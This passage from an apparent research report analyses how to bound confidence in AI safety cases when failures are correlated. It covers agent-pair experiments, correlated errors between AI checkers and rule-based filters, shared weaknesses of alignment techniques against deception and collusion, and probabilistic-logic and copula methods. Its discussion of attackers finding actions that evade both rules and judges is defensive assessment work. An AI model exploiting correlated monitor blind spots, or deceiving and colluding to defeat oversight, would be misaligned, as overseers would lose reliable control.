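Comparisons of existing models cannot isolate the effect of using the same model twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied this deliberately in an experiment with 18,000 missions, after registering their hypotheses and sample sizes. In each mission, two AI agents worked in sequence on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. A program with fixed rules scored each agent.

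The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and on a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000.

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, product rule | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
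| Other model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Other model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When the agents used the same model, they failed together nearly as often as the Fréchet bound of 37.2% allows. Both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% given by the product rule. The rule underestimates joint failure and joint success by the same 21.6 percentage points, as the algebra requires. It would therefore badly underrate this pair for a task that needs both agents to succeed, and badly overrate it for a task that needs only one.

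Using a different model reduced the dependence, but most of it remained. Among missions in which at least one agent failed, both failed in 90% when they used the same model and in 79% when one used the model from another vendor.

The data did not support the researchers' other prediction, that switching to a different vendor would reduce dependence more than switching to a different model from the same vendor. Failures overlapped less with the same vendor, at 74%, but that figure is misleading because the smaller model was weaker and failed alone in 757 missions. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for the same model, 131 for a different model from the same vendor and 107 for a different vendor. The difference between the last two was within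 sampling error.

The experiment tried only one replacement model from each vendor, so this null result does not show that changing vendor is pointless. The replacements also differed in ability, so the effect of a different model is hard to separate from the effect of a better or worse one. The researchers chose the odds ratio as their main measure for this comparison only after seeing the data, although the measure they had registered did not support the predicted order either.

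Also, the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so a bad handover could have caused some of the joint failures. But the same strong dependence appeared in two smaller experiments where the agents worked separately, so handovers cannot explain all of it.

In another 1,901 missions, a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, failed only 33 times. The second agent also failed all 33 times, though only about two joint failures would be expected if the agents failed independently. The product of the two agents' failure rates was too low by a factor of about 17, compared with about 2.5 in the main experiment. Handovers may account for much of this, but the result fits the earlier formula, in which rarer failures allow a larger relative error.

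### Fewer errors or different errors

Someone choosing a second model as a checker can look for one that makes few mistakes or one that makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared the two by splitting the rate at which both models accept the same false statement into two terms:

joint error = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

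Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' separate error rates. The first term is the product rule and the second is the covariance. The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They read each model's judgement either from its text output or by applying a simple classifier, called a probe, to its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairs jointly accepted 9.1% of the false statements. Independent errors accounted for 5.4 percentage points of this and correlation for 3.7.

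Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than the model family it comes from.

That conclusion depends on the high error rates in their tests. A product of 5.4% corresponds to two models that are each wrong about 23% of the time. If each were wrong only 1% of the time and the correlation were 0.28, the average they measured, the product would be 0.01% and the covariance 0.28%. Nearly all the joint error would come from correlation, and halving the correlation would reduce it about as much as halving both error rates. Safeguards against catastrophic harm should have error rates much closer to 1% than to 23%.

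Pairing a language model with a different kind of checker may produce more independent errors than pairing it with another language model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, which is about what the product rule predicts. Some combinations of rules and judge showed slightly negative dependence.

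How well a check performed on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When Yang extended the rules, the rules' miss rate on their own fell by a fifth, but adding the extra rules to the original rules and any panel of three judges caught nothing more.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the checks. A real attacker can search for actions that both the rules and the judge miss, rather than picking actions at random. The near-independence Yang measured is therefore good evidence about an agent's ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

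### From counted failures to an assessor's doubts

These experiments all count failures over many cases, so their correlations do not estimate the dependence between an assessor's doubts about particular claims. If an assessor applied Kohli's correlation of 0.39 to two sub-claims, each held with confidence 0.90, their confidence that both are true would rise from 0.81 to 0.845, although they had learned nothing about either sub-claim.

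After 6,000 same-model missions, an assessor can be almost certain that the first agent fails in fewer than 42% of missions of this kind, and the second in fewer than 40%. Because there is hardly any doubt about either claim, dependence between the claims barely matters, even though the agents nearly always fail together.

Counts of joint failures are most useful when the claim is about joint failure. A developer who wants to claim that two filters together miss fewer than 1% of attacks can test them together rather than multiply two separate miss rates. The result supports a single claim, so the developer doesn't need to assume that the filters are independent. If the developer has tested only some of the combinations, a linear program can still bound the miss rates of the others.

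Kohli's counts also affect how confident an assessor should be when AI models do the reviewing. If nine models check a sub-claim and all accept it, the 9.1% error rate that Kohli found for unanimous verdicts is a far better starting point than the 0.02% that independence would give. It is only a starting point, because reviewing a safety claim is quite unlike comparing two sentences, and Kohli's judges included models, such as GPT-4o, that are now well behind the best.

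### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

For claims that are simply true or false, assessors can instead list the conditions that would make several of them false together. Dung and Mai attempt this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as intended:

- training on human ratings of a model's answers
- training on ratings from another AI
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
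- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- iterated amplification, in which a human splits tasks into parts for weaker AIs and a stronger AI learns from the combined result
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals

They then judge whether each technique would be vulnerable under seven conditions. These include very large or very sudden advances in AI capabilities, models that begin early in training to pretend to be aligned, collusion between AI systems, and good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

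They judge that human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, are all vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to training that generalises poorly. If this is right, a developer who combined these three techniques would have much less protection than they would calculate by multiplying the techniques' failure probabilities.

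The analysis is theoretical and includes no measurements or probabilities. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition might still fail independently when it occurs. The researchers chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which makes some overlap unavoidable. The text and summary table are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while the text describes it as possibly prone to both. The researchers call the work exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

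Their most hopeful suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because almost every condition on the list leaves at least one of them working. That holds when the conditions occur one at a time, but they also say that early deception could defeat representation engineering and collusion could defeat debate, so a model that did both could defeat both methods. An assessor would therefore need to know how likely deception and collusion are to occur together, and a system that deceives its developers seems more likely than others to collude.

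## Tighter bounds from partial knowledge

An assessor often knows something about how sub-claims are related without knowing their full joint distribution. One sub-claim may imply another, or the assessor may be able to judge how likely two are to be true together. The assessor can then use linear programming to find the narrowest interval for the main claim's probability that this knowledge justifies, without further assumptions about how the sub-claims are related. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to equations and inequalities that constrain other weighted sums of the same unknowns.

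### Setting up the program

The method, known as probabilistic logic, has four steps:

1. List every combination of true and false claims. With n claims there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three claims give eight.
2. Give each combination an unknown probability. None may be negative, and they must add up to one.
3. Write down what the assessor knows as equations or inequalities. Confidence of 0.90 in A, for example, means that the four combinations in which A is true have a total probability of 0.90.
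4. Add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the main claim is true, and find the smallest and largest values this sum can take.

Both bounds are sharp, because for each one the solver finds a joint distribution that satisfies every condition and attains the bound. If the assessor enters only the separate confidences (0.90, 0.85 and 0.80), the program returns the Fréchet bounds for the conjunction, 0.55 and 0.80.

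Now suppose the assessor also has confidence 0.80 that A and B are both true, 0.75 for A and C, and 0.72 for B and C. Each figure is higher than the product of the two separate confidences, so the assessor believes that all three pairs are positively dependent. There are now seven equations for eight unknowns, so fixing t, the probability that all three sub-claims are true, determines the other seven unknowns.

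| True sub-claims | Probability | At the lowest t | At the highest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | t | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| A and B only | 0.80 − t | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| A and C only | 0.75 − t | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| B and C only | 0.72 − t | 0.05 | 0 |
| A only | t − 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| B only | t − 0.67 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C only | t − 0.67 | 0 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.72 − t | 0.05 | 0 |

No entry can be negative, so t must be at least 0.67 (from the rows "B only" and "C only") and at most 0.72 (from the rows "B and C only" and "None"). This interval is a fifth as wide as before and excludes the product rule's figure of 0.612.

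The lower bound can also be checked by hand. B is true with probability 0.85. A is false in 0.05 of that (0.85 − 0.80), and C is false in 0.13 of it (0.85 − 0.72). Even if A and C are never false together when B is true, 0.67 remains in which all three are true. In general,

P(A, B and C) ≥ P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B)

The same inequality holds with A or C in the middle. The sharp lower bound is the largest of the three bounds, or zero if all three are negative.

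A solver produces such an argument automatically. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose solution assigns a weight to each input. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (Hooker, 2019) explains that these weights encode a proof of the bound. Here they can be 1 for each of the two pairs and −1 for B, which gives the inequality above. A reviewer can therefore verify the bound without trusting the software.

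### Which pairs matter

Some joint judgements narrow the interval for the conjunction much more than others. The table shows that interval when the assessor knows the joint probabilities for only some pairs of sub-claims.

| Pairs known | Interval for all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| B and C | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| A and B, A and C | 0.65 to 0.75 |
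| A and B, B and C | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| All three pairs | 0.67 to 0.72 |

B and C are the most useful pair to know about because they are the two weakest sub-claims. Once the assessor has also included the pair A and B, adding A and C does not tighten the bounds further.

Pairwise knowledge also helps when the parent claim can survive a false sub-claim.

| The parent claim needs | Separate confidences only | With all three pairs |
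|---|---|---|
| All three sub-claims | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| A, and either B or C | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Any two of the three | 0.775 to 1 | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| Any one of the three | 0.90 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

The distribution with t = 0.67 is the worst case for the first and last rows and the best case for the middle two. Assessors therefore have to run the program separately for each argument structure.

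Pairwise information is less useful for assessing redundancy than the last row suggests. If three claims each have confidence 0.90 and every pair is exactly independent, the probability that all three are true must lie between 0.72 and 0.73, a range narrow enough for most purposes. But the probability that all three are false can be anything from 0 to 0.01, up to ten times the product rule's 0.001.

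### Boole, Hailperin and Nilsson

The general problem also goes back to Boole in 1854, about ninety years before linear programming. He wanted to know what the probabilities of some statements imply about the probability of another, whatever logical form the statements take. According to Hooker, Boole thought this work more important than Boolean algebra. His method eliminated the unknown probabilities one at a time. It also produced the requirements the given probabilities must meet to be consistent, which he called "conditions of possible experience".

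In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin recognised that Boole's problem was a linear program. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, credit him with this formulation and the suggestion that inputs could be intervals, such as "between 0.80 and 0.90". Hailperin also proved that the sharp lower bound is the largest of a finite list of linear expressions in the inputs, and the sharp upper bound is the smallest of another such list. The three inequalities for pairs are an example. Adams and Levine independently formulated the same linear program in 1975.

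Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, introduced the idea to artificial intelligence, where researchers were building expert systems from rules that their experts only partly believed. He described each consistent combination of true and false sentences as a set of possible worlds, and defined a sentence's probability as the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. His main example was the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q:

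P(if P then Q) + P(P) − 1 ≤ P(Q) ≤ P(if P then Q)

Hooker works through a longer chain. If A has probability 0.9, "if A then B" has 0.8 and "if B then C" has 0.4, the probability of C lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the three doubts (0.1, 0.2 and 0.6). The upper limit is 0.4 because "if B then C" is true whenever C is true, so C can't be more probable than "if B then C".

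In these calculations, "if A then B" means "A is false or B is true", which logicians call a material conditional. An assessor who says "if the test exercises are realistic, I am 80% confident that the model is harmless" almost certainly means a conditional probability, the probability of B among the cases where A holds. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If A has probability 0.1 and B is never true when A is, the conditional probability is zero, but the material conditional has probability 0.9 because A is usually false.

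The difference is smaller when the claims are strong. If A has confidence 0.9, a material conditional at 0.8 puts B between 0.70 and 0.80, and a conditional probability of 0.8 puts it between 0.72 and 0.82. Assessors only have to enter the one they mean, because the program can use either. It represents "B has probability 0.8 given A" as the linear equation P(A and B) = 0.8 × P(A).

Nilsson also described how to get a single answer by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least information to the inputs. When the inputs are separate confidences, this distribution makes the claims independent, so it gives the same 0.612 as the product rule. With the three pairs added, it gives about 0.687. Both are reasonable central values, but neither is a guarantee.

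### Logical relations between claims

Some combinations of true and false sub-claims are impossible. The claim that a model cannot complete any stage of a cyberattack implies that it cannot complete a whole attack, so the first claim cannot be true while the second is false. The assessor removes such combinations from the list, which can narrow the interval but not widen it.

If C implies B in the common example, all three sub-claims are true whenever A and C are, so the lower bound rises from 0.55 to 0.70. The increase of 0.15 equals B's doubt, because B can be false only when C is also false.

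Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, found a less obvious gain. They study claims of the form "A if H", which are true or false only when the condition H holds. Confidence in such a claim is the probability of A given H. To give a value to the conjunction of "A if H" and "B if K" when one of the conditions may not arise, they treat it as a bet:

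- It pays 1 if both conditions hold and both claims are true.
- It pays nothing if either claim proves false.
- If only one condition holds and its claim is true, it pays the assessor's confidence in the other claim.
- If neither condition holds, the assessor gets the stake back.

Confidence in the conjunction is the fair price of this bet. If the claims and conditions are logically unrelated, the price can lie anywhere between the Fréchet bounds. But if the same claim A appears under both conditions, the lower bound rises to the product of the two confidences. Suppose A is "the agent obeys its safety rules", and an assessor has confidence 0.90 in A if a user is malicious and 0.80 in A if a tool malfunctions. The price is then at least 0.72, compared with the Fréchet lower bound of 0.70.

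The reason is clearest when the two conditions never occur together. If a user is malicious, the bet pays 0.80 with probability 0.90. If a tool malfunctions, it pays 0.90 with probability 0.80. The expected payment is 0.72 either way. If the conditions can occur together, the agent's behaviour when they do makes both claims true or both false, so the price may be higher.

Here the product is a guaranteed minimum even without assuming independence. It exceeds the Fréchet bound by only the product of the two doubts, and this gain disappears when the conditionals concern different claims. The result therefore does not justify multiplying the three confidences in the common example.

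### Claims that appear in more than one branch

Large safety cases are trees, so it is natural to assess them one step at a time, from the evidence up to the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) aggregate probabilities this way in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Doing the same with bounds gives a valid result, but it can be too loose when a claim appears more than once, as in the earlier "any two of the three" example.

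Suppose a main claim needs two branches. The first needs A and B, the second needs A and C, and each of the three claims has confidence 0.9. A might be the claim that the test environment matches the real one. An assessor who works step by step finds confidence of at least 0.8 in each branch, and then at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 in the main claim. The linear program for the whole tree gives a lower bound of 0.7, because it counts the doubt about A only once.

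The gap between the stepwise limit on doubt and the true limit grows with the number of branches. If k branches each combine A with one claim of their own, and every claim has doubt d, the stepwise limit is 2kd and the true limit is (k + 1)d. With five branches and a confidence of 0.95 in each claim, the stepwise method guarantees an overall confidence of only 0.50, while the program guarantees 0.70.

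A stepwise calculation can also make the upper bound too loose, because it doesn't account for A being a single point of failure. Suppose either of the two branches were enough for the main claim. Each branch could have confidence 0.9, and together they might cover every case, so the stepwise upper bound would be 1. But both branches fail if A is false, so confidence in the main claim cannot exceed 0.9.

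When no claim appears twice and the assessor knows only the confidence in each claim separately, working step by step gives bounds as tight as those from the full program. This is because any distribution for one branch can be combined with any distribution for another, so the worst cases can all occur together. If the assessor also has a judgement about a pair of claims in separate branches, the full program can use it directly, but a stepwise calculation cannot.

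### The cost of computing the bounds

The number of unknowns doubles with each added claim. Ten claims give 1,024 unknowns, twenty give about a million, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Nilsson thought his methods became impractical at around a dozen sentences.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that even deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent, a problem called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-hard. If every probability is 1, it becomes the classic problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical statements, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

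In practice, solvers do far better than the worst case suggests. Even an enormous program has a small solution, as *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes for a related problem. With m equations, some best solution gives at most m combinations a probability above zero. The common example has four equations, and its extreme distributions used only four of the eight combinations.

Column generation exploits this by starting with a few combinations, searching for one that would improve the result, adding it, and repeating until none exists. Jaumard, Hansen and Poggi de Aragão developed the approach for these problems in *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic*. The search for the next combination can itself be NP-hard, but Hansen and colleagues reported in 1999 that ordinary workstations could handle up to 500 sentences, a number of claims that few safety arguments exceed.

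*Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) criticises Nilsson's full procedure for giving no result until it finishes. An assessor can always simplify the problem by leaving out some of the known facts, which only widens the interval, but leaving out combinations is dangerous because the worst case may be among them.

Nilsson's own approximation does the latter. It starts with the combination closest to the given probabilities and adds others by reversing one truth value at a time, then two, as long as computing power allows. If it stopped after single reversals in the common example, it would keep only the combinations with at most one false sub-claim. It would then give a confidence of 1 that at least one of the three is true, when only 0.90 is guaranteed. Ending column generation early can cause the same kind of error.

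A safer shortcut for large conjunctions needs no solver. In Boros's *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, a survey of fast bounds, one due to Hunter and Worsley improves the sum of doubts by subtracting some overlaps:

doubt(parent) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ − (overlaps along a tree)

An overlap is the probability that two sub-claims are both false. The tree is any set of n − 1 pairs that links all n sub-claims without forming a loop. If k sub-claims are false, at most k − 1 of the chosen pairs consist of two false sub-claims, so subtracting the number of those pairs from k leaves at least 1. The bound therefore holds however the sub-claims depend on one another.

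In the common example, the pairwise confidences imply overlaps of 0.05 for A and B, 0.05 for A and C, and 0.07 for B and C. Subtracting the overlaps for A and B and for B and C from 0.45 leaves 0.33, which gives a lower bound of 0.67, the same as the program's. For larger arguments the formula may fall short of the sharp bound, but it needs far fewer judgements. With twenty sub-claims, a tree uses only 19 of the 190 pairs. With ten sub-claims at confidence 0.95, nine overlaps of 0.03 would raise the guaranteed confidence from 0.50 to 0.77.

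### A certificate from measured successes

When claims are about how often components work, developers can measure the joint probabilities, though only with sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a guarantee that accounts for that error. Their method starts by counting how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds on the same task, and so on for larger groups. It then puts a confidence interval around each measured rate, wide enough that there is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain their true rates. Finally, a linear program finds the lowest probability of all the agents succeeding that any joint distribution compatible with those intervals allows.

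If the intervals contain the true rates, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the minimum cannot exceed the true probability of joint success. The certificate therefore doesn't require choosing and fitting a model of dependence, a step that can go wrong unnoticed.

They tested it on 717 missions in which four agents ran on the same model, and all four succeeded in 53.28% of them. In a related part of the study, agents on this model succeeded about 61% of the time. At that rate, the agents' separate success rates give a lower bound of zero on the chance that all four succeed, and the product rule would give only about 14%.

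| Rates used | Interval if the measured rates were exact | Guaranteed floor with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| Three-way successes added (14 rates) | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

Adding the four three-way rates raised the floor by 16.6 percentage points without any new missions. Most of that gain comes from reducing the effect of sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, pairs alone would give a floor of 0.5077, and the three-way rates would add only two points. But computing a bound from pairs involves adding and subtracting many uncertain rates, so their errors accumulate. Three-way rates are closer to the quantity of interest and require fewer additions and subtractions.

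Measuring more rates could in principle lower the floor, because each extra rate needs its own interval, and keeping the overall error at 5% then makes every interval wider. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a version of the method that sets the widths in advance for all 14 rates, so adding a rate can never lower the floor. With ten rates, this version gives a floor of 0.2357 instead of 0.2455.

In this experiment, all four agents had attempted the same missions, so counting joint successes directly gives a tighter bound than the program does, about 0.50 with a standard one-sided 95% confidence bound. Developers who had never tested all four together would get a bound about nine percentage points weaker with three-way data and about 25 points weaker with pairwise data.

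The guarantee also assumes that the missions are independent and represent the work the agents will do. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the first assumption by allowing for more clustering among missions than they had measured, which lowered the floor by at most 2.7 points. They do not extend the certificate to other kinds of mission or to upgraded models, so a developer who changes the model needs new counts.

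### Joint judgements about one-off claims

One-off claims, such as "the exercises resemble real attacks", have no set of past cases in which to count how often they are true together. An assessor who wants to use more than the separate confidence in each claim therefore has to judge how the claims depend on one another.

A conditional question is usually the easiest to answer: "If you learned that B was true, how confident would you be in A?" An answer of 0.94, multiplied by the 0.85 confidence in B, gives the pairwise figure of 0.80. Asking the reverse question checks this answer. Confidence in B given A should be about 0.89, because multiplying that by the 0.90 confidence in A also gives 0.80. If the assessor answers 0.85, the two answers are inconsistent, because the second treats the claims as independent and the first does not.

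Assessors do not have to give exact figures. If each of the three pairwise confidences in the common example could be 0.02 higher or lower, the interval for the conjunction widens from 0.67–0.72 to 0.63–0.74, which is still less than half as wide as the Fréchet interval. The program also accepts comparisons, such as "these two are more likely to be true together than those two".

Suppose the assessor makes only the weaker judgement that no pair of sub-claims is negatively dependent. The probability that both sub-claims in a pair hold is then at least 0.765, 0.72 and 0.68 for the three pairs, and the lower bound for the conjunction rises from 0.55 to 0.60. That is nearly the product rule's 0.612, and the assumption is much easier to defend than independence when the sub-claims share a team and a base model. The assumption does not raise the guaranteed confidence for redundancy, which stays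 at 0.90.

When sub-claims are redundant, the assessor needs an upper limit on the probability that they are false together. If the assessor is sure that the probability of A and B both being false is at most 0.03, the probability that all three sub-claims are false is also at most 0.03, and confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.97. Such a limit is hard to justify without evidence, because the assessor must rule out common faults that nobody has thought of.

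An assessor who obtains the pairwise figures by multiplying has put the independence assumption into the program as if it were knowledge. The resulting bounds will be narrow and look rigorous, but they will be no better supported than the product rule. A safety case that uses joint judgements should therefore record the reason for each one, as it would for any other evidence.

### What inconsistent inputs reveal

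Once an assessor enters more than the separate confidences, the program may have no solution. Suppose they keep 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the three sub-claims and make these judgements about the pairs:

- A is closely tied to B, so both are true with probability 0.84.
- A is closely tied to C, so both are true with probability 0.79.
- B and C are independent, so both are true with probability 0.68.

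Each judgement is possible on its own, but no joint distribution satisfies all three. A is false with probability 0.10. The first two judgements imply that A is false while B is true with probability 0.01, and that A is false while C is true with probability 0.01. All three sub-claims must therefore be false with probability at least 0.08. But if B and C are independent, they are both false with probability only 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.

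An assessor could easily hold these views without noticing that they conflict. They might see that two claims both depend on how realistic the test exercises are, yet treat the claims as unrelated because different people collected the evidence. The conflict shows that the assessor overlooked what a shared dependence on A implies for B and C.

Applying a cautious rule to every part of the argument can also create conflicts. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that setting every conjunction of three claims to its lower Fréchet bound may be inconsistent. If three claims each have confidence 0.6, any one pair can be at its lower bound of 0.2, which requires that the two claims are never both false. All three pairs cannot be at that bound at once, because the three probabilities of being false add up to 1.2, so at least two of the claims must sometimes be false together.

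The philosopher and statistician Bruno de Finetti explained why inconsistency matters even for purely subjective probabilities. Someone who will trade bets at inconsistent odds can be made to lose whatever happens. In the example above, the assessor would pay 0.84 for a bet that pays 1 if A and B are both true, and 0.79 for a similar bet on A and C. They would also sell a bet on A for 0.90 and one on B and C for 0.68. These trades have a net cost of 0.05. The bets they bought never pay more than the bets they sold in any of the eight combinations, so they always lose at least 0.05.

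Software can repair inconsistent inputs. Nilsson suggested moving them to nearby consistent values, with larger changes to the less trusted figures. Hansen and colleagues give a linear program that widens the inputs by the smallest total amount, and another method that removes as few inputs as possible. Here the smallest total change is 0.05, which could be made by raising the figure for B and C from 0.68 to 0.73, lowering the figure for A and B to 0.79, or raising confidence in A to 0.95.

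The conjunction has confidence 0.73 under the repair that puts B and C at 0.73, and 0.68 under the repair that puts A and B at 0.79. The program's output does not show which judgement was wrong, so the assessors have to return to their reasons for each before they use either figure.

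## Copulas: assuming a form of dependence

The linear program gives an interval, which can be wide if the assessor can make few judgements about how the sub-claims are related. A copula gives a single figure without assuming independence, but the assessor has to assume a particular form of dependence. For true-or-false claims, there is rarely evidence about which form is right.

### Sklar's theorem and its limits

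Statisticians developed copulas for measured quantities, such as the lifetimes of two pumps. They first replace each measurement with a score between 0 and 1 that gives its rank, so a pump that outlasts 30% of similar pumps scores 0.30. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original quantity was, so any remaining pattern between two sets of scores comes from dependence. A copula is the joint distribution of the scores:

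C(u, v) = P(first score ≤ u and second score ≤ v)

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution of several quantities consists of each quantity's own distribution and a copula that joins them. Conversely, joining any such distributions with any copula gives a valid joint distribution. If the quantities vary continuously, each joint distribution has only one copula.

To apply this to a claim with confidence 0.90, the assessor imagines that the claim has a hidden score and is true if the score is at most 0.90. For two claims with confidence 0.90 and 0.80, the probability that both are true is then C(0.90, 0.80), and the copula's values at other points don't affect the answer. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, points out that copulas of very different shapes can agree at this one point, so even perfect knowledge of how two true-or-false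 variables are related would not identify the copula. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) adds that any copula can still be used to construct a valid joint distribution.

With more claims, the joint distribution determines the copula's values at a grid of points, as *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) explains. For three claims, the separate confidences do not determine four of these values, one for each pair and one for all three together.

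### Independence and the two extremes

Every copula gives a figure inside the Fréchet interval. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, three copulas mark out the scale:

| Dependence | Copula | Both true |
|---|---|---|
| As negative as possible | max(0, u + v − 1) | 0.70 |
| Independent | u × v | 0.72 |
| As positive as possible | min(u, v) | 0.80 |

Independence is only a fifth of the way up the interval.

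For three or more claims, the lower extreme is no longer a copula. Its formula would require every pair of claims to be at that pair's lower bound at the same time, which is impossible for the three claims with confidence 0.6 discussed earlier. If two scores move in opposite directions, a third cannot move opposite to both. The Fréchet lower bound is still sharp, because some copula reaches it for any given set of confidences, but no single copula reaches it for every set.

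### Formulas that leave the interval

Some simpler ways of allowing for dependence can give impossible answers. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, discuss the most obvious one, which adds a correlation term to the product:

P(both true) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁d₁p₂d₂)

The formula holds only for correlations that the two probabilities allow. With confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, r must lie between −0.17 and 0.67. An assessor who enters r = 0.8 because the claims seem closely related gets 0.816, but the probability that both claims are true cannot exceed 0.80.

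Copulas avoid this problem because every permitted setting gives a possible answer. But the setting is not an ordinary correlation. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, Ferson and colleagues find that a correlation of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.101 that both occur. A setting of 0.2 on their scale for the Frank copula, one of the standard families, gives 0.0695, close to the 0.064 for independent events.

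Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, uses a different shortcut to analyse a layered defence for government chatbots. Patil estimates that a gradual, multi-turn attack gets past four of the layers with probabilities 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. If the layers fail independently, it gets past all four with probability 0.045%. To allow for dependence, Patil interpolates between this product and the probability for the "worst layer", using a correlation factor ρ:

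P(all bypassed) = product^(1 − ρ) × worst^ρ

An attack that gets past all four layers must get past the human reviewers, who miss 5%, so the Fréchet upper limit is 5%. Patil's figure for a correlation factor of 0.7 is 8.2%. The published figures also differ from what the formula gives, whether "worst" means the weakest layer or the smallest of the four probabilities:

| Correlation factor | Published figure | Formula with 0.30 | Formula with 0.05 |
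|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | not given | 30% | 5% |

With 0.30, the formula exceeds the limit once the correlation factor is above about 0.72. With 0.05, it always stays within the limits and is then a valid copula in which a single shock can defeat every layer at once.

The 8.2% estimate is cautious, but it cannot be right if the four inputs are correct, because by Patil's own estimates attackers would beat the human reviewers alone less than 8.2% of the time. Patil presents the figure as roughly a tenfold improvement on single-layer defences, which attackers beat more than 90% of the time, but says that the correlation factor is a guess and that the layers need testing together.

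### Families with the same strength

The computed confidence depends on the family of copulas as well as the strength of the dependence, because different families distribute the same overall dependence differently. Kendall's tau is a common measure of that strength. If two pairs of scores are drawn at random, tau is the probability that the pair with the higher first score also has the higher second score, minus the probability that it has the lower second score. When tau is 0.5, the pair with the higher first score also has the higher second one three times out of four.

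Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, give formulas for the usual families. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas are

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

and a tau of 0.5 corresponds to θ = 2 in both. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, the Clayton copula gives (1.235 + 1.563 − 1)^(−1/2) = 0.746. The Frank copula, with θ of about 5.74, has the same tau.

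| Copula | Both true | Both false | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.720 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Clayton | 0.746 | 0.046 | 4 |
| Frank | 0.762 | 0.062 | 9 |
| Gumbel | 0.781 | 0.081 | 29 |

The choice of copula family changes confidence in a conjunction by 3.5 percentage points. In a redundancy, doubt is 4.6% with one family and 8.1% with another.

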